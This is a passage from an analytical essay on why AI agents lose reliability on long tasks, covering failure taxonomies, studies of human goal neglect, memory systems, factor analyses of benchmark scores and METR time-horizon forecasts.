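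The drop on the robot tasks was especially steep. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, 41% at the next level, and 26% and 7% at the two levels after that. If failures only compounded, it would take about a dozen independent tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, to bring the rate down to 41%. The model wrote the whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so the drop cannot be a case of accuracy falling during a run, but the longer tasks did require more complicated plans.

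To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a language model assign each failure to one of seven categories. They checked its labels on 40 failed runs using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts reached 0.61 with each other, and the model reached 0.84 with one person. This agreement is respectable for so few runs, but it shows only that the judges apply the labels in similar ways.

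*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* concludes that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, it reports the share of each type of failure by model and type of task, not by length, so these figures can't show whether the shares change as tasks get longer. Planning errors were the largest group for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. "Memory limitation", meaning that the agent had lost earlier text or could not hold enough of it, accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2% of Claude's. "Catastrophic forgetting" and false assumptions together made up about 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.4% for Claude.

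The category closest to self-conditioning, "history error accumulation", appeared only in command-line tasks, where it accounted for 0.1% of failures. Sinha and colleagues had estimated 20 to 48% for similar failures. The tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests the estimates depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. For example, a run that starts with a bad plan and then repeats it could reasonably be classified as either a planning failure or accumulated error.

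One of HORIZON's examples shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. A shopping agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It twice opened the order page and then left for the video games section. On its third visit to the order page, it noted the correct total, $365.42, but said it would report the figure after visiting video games. It ran out of steps before answering. HORIZON classifies this run as accumulated errors, but describes another run with the same order and detour as a case of information "no longer retained in its working memory". The agent could also have misjudged the sequence of its subtasks from the start, which would be a planning error.

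Three of the command-line examples end with the agent abandoning its work to answer an unrelated question about how many files are in a system folder called /etc. The repetition suggests that the question came from the agents' input, perhaps from a worked example or another part of the task. If so, the agents followed the wrong piece of text rather than forgetting their goal, and a larger memory would not have helped. A researcher could test this by removing the question from the input and running the task again.

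### Losing the objective while it is still in the text

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They split web tasks in two so that the second half depended on the first. An agent might look for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants near "that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the text was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long, but it still contained everything the agent needed.

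Without the unrelated records, o4-mini succeeded at 46% of tasks and GPT-4.1 at 44%. With 150,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 21% and 3%. Not all of the drop is due to length, because after inserting the records, the researchers also moved the agent to the last unrelated website, so it had to find its way back before it could begin.

GPT-4.1 did not return to the right site in 72% of runs. Agents that failed this way tended to continue with the most recent unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp. Others recovered only part of what they needed. One agent remembered which cruise company's site to use but forgot the route, ran a general search and declared the task finished. o4-mini returned to the right site but still failed in 37% of runs.

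GPT-4.1 was stuck in a loop when it reached the step limit in 44% of runs, o4-mini in 43% and Claude 3.7 in 17%. Most agents could not break out even when instructed to recognise a loop and try something else. The mix of failures showed no clear trend as the text got longer, which is another reason to doubt that memory failures reliably make up a larger share of failures in longer tasks.

### Neglected rules and repeated slips in people

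People can also fail to do what they know they are supposed to do, which psychologists call goal neglect. *Binet's Error* describes a test for it in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash by. They must report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a cue appears. Many understand and remember the instructions but don't follow all of them.

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured goal neglect in 88 adults. They taught each person two tasks with five rules each, such as which key to press for a certain pair of animals. Each person had to state the correct response for every rule before starting. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if the person got fewer than 25% of its trials right. People neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule correctly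 at the end. Some may have been trying to follow a rule but too slow to apply it, since each display lasted only two seconds.

This resembles an agent that ignores an instruction still present in its text, but the human failure depends on how complicated the instructions are, not on how long the task has been going on. In earlier work by Duncan's group, people neglected a rule more often when they had heard more rules, even if they knew that the extra rules wouldn't apply in the current block. Duncan and colleagues think that people have to build a mental program from the instructions and that parts of it can fail to take effect. The closest parallel is therefore an agent with a long list of instructions, whether or not it has been working for hours.

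Goal neglect also seems more closely related to reasoning than to storage. Scores on the rule tasks correlated with fluid reasoning at .57, compared with .35 for operation span and .38 for digit span. Excluding the rules that people couldn't state at the end didn't change the correlation.

People often slow down after a mistake, which might seem to set them apart from models. The traditional explanation is that they are being more careful. According to *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes*, slowing often goes with better accuracy, though its purpose is still in dispute. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* notes that when a task is so hard that errors are common, people slow down after their rare correct answers instead. Caution can't explain this slowing, which may be a reaction to surprise.

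*People are more error-prone after committing an error* (Adkins, Zhang and Lee, 2024) reports four experiments in which people could not slow down because they had to respond at a fixed moment. They learned which of four keys went with each symbol, and saw the symbol up to two seconds before they had to press the key. After an error, people were less accurate on the next trial, even when they had more than a second to prepare, and they tended to repeat the previous mistake. When trials followed one another without a pause, the estimated chance of correctly carrying out a prepared response was 96% after a correct answer and 91% after an error. With a one-second pause, the difference was only one or two percentage points.

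Sinha and colleagues contrast their models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. That contrast holds over a whole session, but from one trial to the next people show a small effect that looks like self-conditioning. Its cause is less certain than in the models because Adkins and colleagues studied errors that people made on their own, and a spell of inattention could produce two in a row without the first causing the second. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their models by planting the errors.

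### What restores performance

In several experiments, removing part of an agent's written history helped it. If agents failed for the same reason as people with a small working memory, keeping that history should help them, as movable tokens helped the students with their sums. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns of the running-total task, it kept going for much longer, and shorter windows worked better. Each step of that task needs only the latest total. Dropping all but the last few turns isn't safe when an agent has to remember a rule from the first message.

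Asking models to check their work gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models that recalculated the total on each turn did better at first, but they filled their context windows sooner and their performance collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning up a failed attempt before the model used it. The model either revised the attempt, or wrote a general strategy without looking at the attempt and then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The models in the "failed attempt" column were not told to check the attempt.

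| Model and test | Fresh start | Failed attempt | Revised attempt | Filtered attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 59 | 42 | 62 | 46 |
| Nemotron-32B, mathematics | 80 | 68 | 74 | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 50 | 41 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 47 | 27 | 33 | 44 |
| Nemotron-32B, science | 67 | 39 | 48 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B, science | 58 | 23 | 27 | 58 |

Cleaning up always helped here, but it seldom beat a fresh start by much and used at least twice as much computation. The one large gain over a fresh start, Nemotron's 92%, may come from the extra work of writing a strategy first. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but steadily rose with a majority vote over independent attempts.

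The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged an attempt to be wrong. On the 2024 competition problems, where a failed attempt had cut its accuracy from 52% to 18%, the trained model reached 41%. On the 2025 problems in the table, its accuracy when told to check the attempt rose only from 21% to 28%, well below the 59% it scored from a fresh start. The model also got worse at using correct attempts, which matters for an agent because its history contains correct work it needs to build on as well as mistakes.

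Chung and colleagues had the web agent summarise whatever in its history was relevant to the current task. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the performance of three of the four models. The only new text was the agent's own summary, so part of the trouble must have been in picking out relevant information already in the history. Context folding goes further by removing the detail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes how the agent works on a subtask in a separate branch, then replaces the branch with a short summary and carries on, so failed attempts made in the branch no longer remain in the main history. The risk is that a summary can leave out a condition that matters, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

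Albayaydh and colleagues' review cites a study of ten agents in which more computation didn't reliably improve results, whether it was used for longer reasoning or more attempts. Longer reasoning stopped helping once the context became too crowded, and the agents often couldn't identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

Memory systems, which store information outside the context window and bring it back when needed, had mixed results in 2026. Private notes greatly helped Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman hosts, but stored notes added little in Wu and colleagues' follow-up comparison. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested memory on 3,075 questions from three benchmarks. They found that saved notes and passages retrieved from the original record complemented each other, and that the best method depended on the task. Most of the team works at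 MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems.

Lin and colleagues also explain how a memory can be useful in principle and worthless in practice. Suppose an agent has to decide whether project A is finished, whether project B has passed its audit, and whether to release their joint result, which requires both. Each project is equally likely to be ready or not. A mistake about either project costs 1/4 and a mistake about the release costs 1/2. With no information, the best possible guesses have an expected cost of

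1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

If the agent's notes record the status of A but not of B, the best possible decisions give an average loss of 1/4. An agent that assumes nothing is ready unless it has both facts still has an average loss of 3/8, so it gains nothing from the notes even though they contain useful information. Adding the missing fact would help this agent, and so would teaching it to use the fact it already has.

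## Whether long-task reliability is a separate factor across models

If coping with long tasks is a separate ability, models of equal general capability should differ consistently in how well they do it, and these differences should carry over from one kind of long task to another. Testing this requires comparing models, so experiments on single runs can't settle it.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. A model that beats another on long tasks may just be better at everything. A difference that disappears when researchers repeat the tests is noise. A model that copes well with long programming tasks but badly with long web tasks has probably had more training in programming. One way to write the claim is

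log-odds of success = G − D + S · L

where G is the model's general capability, D is the task's difficulty for a typical model, L is its length compared with the average task, and S is the model's own advantage or disadvantage on long tasks. Long tasks can be hard for every model simply because D is high. They reveal a separable factor only if S varies between models, and if a model with a high S on one kind of long task also has a high S on others.

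*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure something close to S. A researcher tests the agent on each stage of a long task separately, from a clean starting point, and multiplies the success rates to predict how often it will finish the whole task. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one. In the paper's example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A high residual means that the agent does worse on the whole task than you would expect from its success on the separate stages.

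Measuring this takes many runs. By Peng and colleagues' approximate formula for the uncertainty, 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task would leave a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3. To look for a factor, researchers would need residuals for dozens of models on several kinds of long task. The closest existing figures are averages. On ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. These averages show that agents do worse when they build on their own earlier changes, but not whether some models are consistently affected more than others of the same ability. Analyses of models as a group have relied on ordinary benchmark scores instead.

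### One general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recounts a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. The first component of a set of human mental tests typically explains 40 to 60%. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for the models because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

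Later analyses also point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used published results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above .76, which implies that any two benchmarks correlate at roughly .58 or more. The research group Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of .73. The median was .79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and .68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

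A general factor that explains 75% of the variance doesn't rule out a smaller, separate one. If two of ten benchmarks involved long tasks, and a separate factor explained a third of the variance in each, that factor would account for less than 7% of the variance in the whole set. An analysis that reports only the general factor could easily miss it.

### Models as a population

Factor analysis was designed for people, who differ for many unrelated reasons. Models differ largely because some are newer and bigger than others. If release date explains 60% of the variance in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, the tests will still correlate at .60. The 60% is realistic, since Krakauer found that release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks.

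Krakauer removed a linear time trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for some of the general factor but far from all of it. However, this correction doesn't account for model size. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones tend to do better on everything.

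Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a proxy for model size. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that treated size as a separate influence on capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved on measures that penalise complexity. Separating out size also makes narrower abilities easier to see. But size contributes to general capability, so how much of a general factor remains depends partly on whether one counts the effects of size as part of it.

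The problem is especially bad for time horizons. Epoch AI points out that METR's results range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank two models that far apart in the same order, so a high correlation between time horizons and a general index is weak evidence that the two measure the same ability.

Models are also related to one another. Many share a developer, a design and much of their training text, and some are versions of a single model. A common formula for the effective number of independent cases is

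n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the size of each family, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. If 156 models came in families of ten with a correlation of .5, they would carry about as much information as 28 unrelated models.

Saturated tests, on which most models score close to 100%, cause a different distortion. They no longer separate most of the models, so their correlations with harder tests fall. Two saturated tests can still correlate with each other because the same few weak models fail both, which can look like a separate factor. Saturation makes it hard to interpret changes over time, such as Krakauer's finding that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. The second group also contained only four models, far too few to show that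 abilities are becoming less correlated.

### Hints of a second factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variance in benchmark scores that remains after the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was borderline, only a little larger than random data of the same shape would produce.

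Still, the second component looks relevant because it gives positive weight to benchmarks that require many actions in sequence: The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSWorld and OSUniverse (operating a computer), and a factory-building game. It gives negative weight to two tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. If the component measured how well models handle tasks that are long in METR's sense, we would expect the mathematics problems to have positive weight too, because they also take experts a long time.

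A high score on the second component means only that a model is better at agent tasks, relative to mathematics and vision, than its general level would suggest. Such a model can still be good at mathematics. The second component has negative weights because all the main weights in the first are positive, so the second has to mix positive and negative weights to be independent of it.

The same arithmetic weakens another apparent sign of specialisation. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24, and took this as evidence of distinct abilities. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. That forces the average correlation among the remainders to about −.25 whether or not there are distinct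 abilities. The negative average is therefore not evidence for them, though the pattern of individual correlations might be.

Epoch AI's second component mostly separates models by company. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's focus on programming agents. If so, one company's training priorities could have produced the whole component, and adding more models from the same two companies would not strengthen the evidence much. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from similar entries in its data, which may have made related models look more alike than they are.

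Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one general factor dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, where a company could raise long-task reliability separately by spending money on it.

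Developers can also influence how their agents work. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much agents plan in writing before they act. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 planned the most, while GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini planned the least, and almost every OpenAI model scored below zero on the planning factor. If planning helps on long tasks, models from one company could share a real advantage that comes from a trained habit and has little to do with memory.

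A summer 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index replaced the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version. None of the four is working memory or an ability to handle long tasks. The agentic one comes closest, since the benchmarks that define it involve long tasks, but those tasks also require programming and tool use.

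The number of axes is also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits settled on the same four axes only after the researchers built in assumptions, including that newer versions of a model tend to improve. The index also includes scores from groups of people, who find some visual and abstract puzzles easy that models find hard. Part of the need for extra axes therefore comes from differences between people and models rather than differences among models.

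### Do working-memory tests agree with one another?

We can test whether working memory explains long-task reliability only if models have a working-memory ability to measure. In people, different working-memory tests rank individuals similarly enough to form a factor. *CogBattery* tests whether this also holds across 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The models took 13 tests in five groups: working memory (digit span, n-back and operation span), cognitive control, memory for lists and sources, social reasoning, and judging one's own answers.

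Two dimensions were stronger than chance would predict. The first explained 39% of the variance and correlated at .80 with the logarithm of model size. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every test, it still explained 27%. The second contrasted the n-back and flanker tests with word-list recall and a betting task. It changed a lot when the researchers resampled the model families, and adding it to the first dimension didn't reliably improve predictions, so it is a poor candidate for a stable ability.

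The researchers then tested the five groups. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted each of its test scores, first from the general dimension in its other scores and then by adding information from tests in the same group. The added information cut the prediction error by 3%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 6%. About 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. In simulations with groups as strong as those in one human sample, the share was almost never that high, so the test could probably have detected groups of that strength. For these 13 tests, knowing that two tests belong to the "working memory" group does little to help predict whether the same models will do well on both.

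Scores on digit span and the n-back correlated at .317 among 345 people but only .076 among the models. The models' scores had reliabilities of at least .97, so random error doesn't explain the low correlation. In models, digit span correlated more strongly with the Stroop test, a test of control, than with the n-back, another test of memory. The correlation between digit span and the Stroop test was .44 in models and .06 in people.

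The weak memory correlation is uncertain. Even if the 54 models were independent, a correlation of .076 would have a 95% interval from about −.20 to .34, which includes the human figure. A more basic problem is that 22 of the models did not accept real matches reliably more often than other letters on the 2-back. Their scores barely measure how much they can keep track of, and Hu and Lewis had already found that some models misunderstand this task. Only three of the 54 models wrote out reasoning before answering. Harder tests that every model understands might produce a factor that this battery missed.

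A small comparison of memory software for agents points the other way. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests six such systems with tasks based on four kinds of memory experiment. Scores on the four correlated at .93 on average, and the paper concludes that they mostly reflect general competence. Correlations between scores for six types of question were lower, with an average of .78 and a minimum of .43. But with only six systems, a correlation of .43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.6 to .9.

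### State tracking and agent scores

A link to agent performance would matter more than agreement between short memory tests. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on keeping track of a changing state, a task that resembles part of an agent's work. In one example, Leo, James and Carol start with 15, 18 and 15 points, and the model must work out Leo's final score from a list of gains, losses and transfers. The updates stay visible, but the model has only 16 tokens for its answer, which leaves little room to write out intermediate totals.

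The models got 84.9% of single arithmetic steps right, but only 31.7% of questions with three to seven updates and 0.8% of those with 100. When Hou and colleagues told them to write out the steps and gave them 512 tokens, accuracy on questions with three to seven updates rose to 88.0%.

Hou and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with its published scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, including over several turns. They measured rank correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Accuracy without written steps had correlations of .42 to .45 with the overall, multi-turn and agentic scores. Accuracy on single-step arithmetic, which requires almost no tracking, had correlations of .69 to .74 with the same scores.

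Models that track state well are also good at arithmetic. The published scores give a τ of about .58 between the two tests, so we can estimate what tracking adds among models with the same arithmetic score. For the overall tool-use score, the calculation is

(.449 − .716 × .577) / √((1 − .716²)(1 − .577²)) = .06

The same calculation gives −.02 for the multi-turn score and .09 for the agentic one. On these figures, general competence could account for almost all of the link between state tracking and tool use.

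The token limit may have hidden a stronger link between tracking and tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 without written steps because it ran out of tokens every time, but 60 out of 60 when it had enough tokens. With the four models that ran out most often excluded, tracking correlated with tool use slightly more strongly than arithmetic did, by up to .10, though the uncertainty intervals still included zero. Arithmetic is a crude measure of general capability because eight of the 18 models had perfect scores.

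Haznitrama and colleagues compared models' scores on a spatial working-memory test with their scores on a longer task, a reading test that presents a long passage one word at a time. In the working-memory test, a model searches numbered boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it already knows are empty. Scores on a hard text version of this test correlated at .43 with reading scores, but with only ten models, that result could easily be due to chance (p = .21). The average of all the study's cognitive tests correlated at .86 with an average of standard benchmarks, which again suggests that a general factor dominates.

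No published study appears to relate models' working-memory scores to their time horizons while holding general capability fixed. An ordinary correlation between the two would not show a separate link, because general capability could explain it. For example, if working memory correlated with horizons at .6, and general capability correlated with working memory at .7 and with horizons at .9, the correlation between working memory and horizons among models of equal general capability would be about −.1. Nguyen and Fithian's data also cover only 26 models. With that many, the correlation after holding general capability fixed would have to exceed about .4 to be distinguishable from chance, even if all the models were unrelated.

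Rating individual tasks could provide more information from the same set of models. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much they demand of each of 18 capabilities, including working memory. They used the ratings to estimate separate ability levels for six AI systems. If someone rated METR's tasks this way, they could check whether, among tasks that take people equally long, some models' performance drops more than others' as the demand on working memory rises. The result would depend on whether the ratings can separate working memory from the other things that make a task hard.

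### Does each model need its own slope?

METR's data can be used to test the claim without a memory test. β is the log-odds of success that a model loses with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. A model whose success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer should have a smaller β than other models. The table shows two made-up models, both with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 1.0 |
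|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 88% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 2% |

Their 80% horizons are about 12 and 23 minutes. The first model does better on the longest tasks but is less dependable on short ones. The 50% horizons alone would not show this difference.

In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions. For each model, Barry left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the tasks left out. The curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best of those compared. This result agrees with Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, which divided up the tasks differently. It is the most direct evidence against a separable factor for length, though it comes from one collection of tasks.

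A shared slope can predict better even when models have different slopes. Suppose the true slopes (β) vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but there are so few tasks that each estimate has a typical error of 0.2. The average squared error is then 0.04 for separate estimates and 0.01 for a shared slope of 0.6. The differences between models could still matter. Two models with 50% horizons of 60 minutes and slopes of 0.5 and 0.7 would have 80% horizons of about 9 and 15 minutes.

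Barry also tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the slopes moved closer to the average, and were best when all the slopes were equal. This is evidence against large differences between models, because with large differences a partial move should have worked best. It is weaker evidence against small differences. In the example above, the best partial move would have a squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.01 for the shared slope, and that gain would be hard to detect with about 230 tasks.

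Even a real difference in slope might not reflect how well a model handles longer tasks. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and left its results on longer tasks unchanged. The fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. On the scale used in the table, β would rise from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The altered record is at least as good on every task, but it makes the model look more sensitive to length because occasional failures on easy tasks no longer flatten the curve.

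Skill at one type of task can also be mistaken for skill at long tasks in general. When Barry removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. The main cause was a handful of machine-learning research optimisation tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. If a model does unusually well on a few long tasks of one type, its curve becomes flatter, whether or not it would do well on other long tasks.

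Errors in the recorded human times also affect the slopes. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If some tasks recorded as eight hours actually take three, success falls less steeply with recorded time than with true time. This distortion may differ between models, since the strongest models' slopes depend most on the few longest tasks. The relationship between human time and difficulty may also be nonlinear, which would give models of different strength different slopes for reasons unrelated to memory.

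Human time may also be the wrong measure of length for this purpose. Two tasks that each take a person four hours may produce histories of very different lengths for an agent. If an agent were unusually bad at keeping track of long histories, its extra failures would then be spread across METR's time scale and would hardly change β.

A model's ability and a task's length don't fully explain GPT-5's all-or-nothing results, or success in the rest of METR's data. If they did, all of a model's runs on the same task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that they did 83% of the time. Much of the gap comes from tasks that are easier or harder for every model than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for some models being better suited to particular tasks, because one number for each model and one for each task did not fully describe how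 the two interact. They assumed, without testing it, that one number per model was a good enough summary, so it remains unknown whether the models' individual strengths and weaknesses are related to length.

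## What separability would mean for time-horizon forecasts

Forecasters who extend METR's trend treat the time horizon as a single quantity that grows at a single rate. If long tasks also depend on a second ability that improves more slowly, growth will slow, perhaps with little warning in past data. The forecast depends on how fast each ability improves, but researchers look for a separable factor by studying how models differ from one another.

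Growth in time horizons could slow even if a factor analysis finds no separate long-task ability. If every model is equally bad at using old text because all of them share a design, the analysis would miss the weakness, since the models don't differ in it, but it could still hold all of them back. So growth could slow even though one slope fits all the models in METR's data well. Conversely, one company's models could have a real advantage on long tasks, and the forecast would still be fine if long-task ability and general ability improved at the same speed.

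### Where the trend stands

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks. The old suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The new one adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

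The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Software can't immediately check the answers to either task. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that software can check, so this kind of work is harder to train for.

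An earlier test found similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

### From trend to forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. The usual extrapolation needs three premises:

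- The horizon tracks one underlying quantity, so getting from a week to a month takes more of whatever got models from an hour to a day.
- That quantity keeps growing at its recent pace.
- A model that can do a month-long benchmark task can also do a month of real work.

If the time horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026 and grows tenfold each year, it will reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks, after one year and about 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years, after two. Someone who accepts the first two premises but not the third would expect these horizons only on benchmarks.

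### One quantity, measured on an uneven scale

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original reason for measuring task length was that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. This suggests two sources of difficulty, which the time horizon combines into one number.

Nguyen and Fithian keep the single number but question the scale. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They replaced that straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which the data could bend:

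log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each model has its own ability α, while all models share β and the curve f, which converts human time into difficulty. The 50% horizon is the time at which f equals α/β.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 20 minutes are only slightly harder for models than tasks that take people 3 minutes, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in horizon. In a made-up example, difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of task length inside the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling outside it, and models gain 1 unit of ability every four months. Their horizon would then take less than three months to grow from 3 minutes to 30, but more than thirteen months to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also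 a tenfold increase.

This hardly changes the horizons of the strongest models, for which the straight and curved versions nearly agree. It matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. After rescaling, the ability values (α) from the curved version matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than that version's own horizons did. The steady line on METR's chart may therefore show a steady rise in general ability across all the tasks, and converting that ability into human hours may be a separate, less reliable step.

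A forecast of month-long horizons depends on the conversion holding for tasks far longer than most of those used for the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. If the curve is steep beyond a day, perhaps because long projects demand a kind of memory that short ones don't, the horizon will grow slowly even if ability keeps rising at the same rate. Another flat stretch would make the horizon grow quickly.

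### Two causes of failure that shrink at different speeds

The effect of a second ability that improves slowly is easiest to see with the hazard, which is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If the hazard is small and constant, an agent has an even chance of completing about 0.69/hazard steps, so halving the hazard doubles this horizon.

Suppose two causes contribute to the hazard. One, which could be weak reasoning, accounts for 75% of failures today and halves every 3.6 months. The other, which could be losing track of earlier information, accounts for 25% and halves once a year. After m months, the horizon has grown by a factor of

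1 / (0.75 × 2^(−m/3.6) + 0.25 × 2^(−m/12))

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard from the fast-shrinking cause | 75 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Hazard from the slow-shrinking cause | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Total hazard | 100 | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| Growth of the horizon | 1 | 5-fold | 14-fold |
| Growth if both shrank at the faster rate | 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

After two years, a horizon that started at one working week would be about 14 weeks long instead of about two years long. By then the slow cause would account for 89% of failures, and the horizon's doubling time would have risen to nearly ten months and would still be rising toward twelve months.

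This would have been hard to predict from past data. In the same model run backwards, the slow cause accounts for only 6% of failures a year ago, and the horizon grows eightfold over that year instead of tenfold. Estimates as noisy as METR's could not distinguish eightfold from tenfold growth.

The horizon in the example currently doubles every 4.4 months, more slowly than the observed 3.6 months. To match the observed rate, the fast cause has to halve every 2.9 months. The horizon then grows 6-fold in one year and 15-fold in two, so the correction makes little difference.

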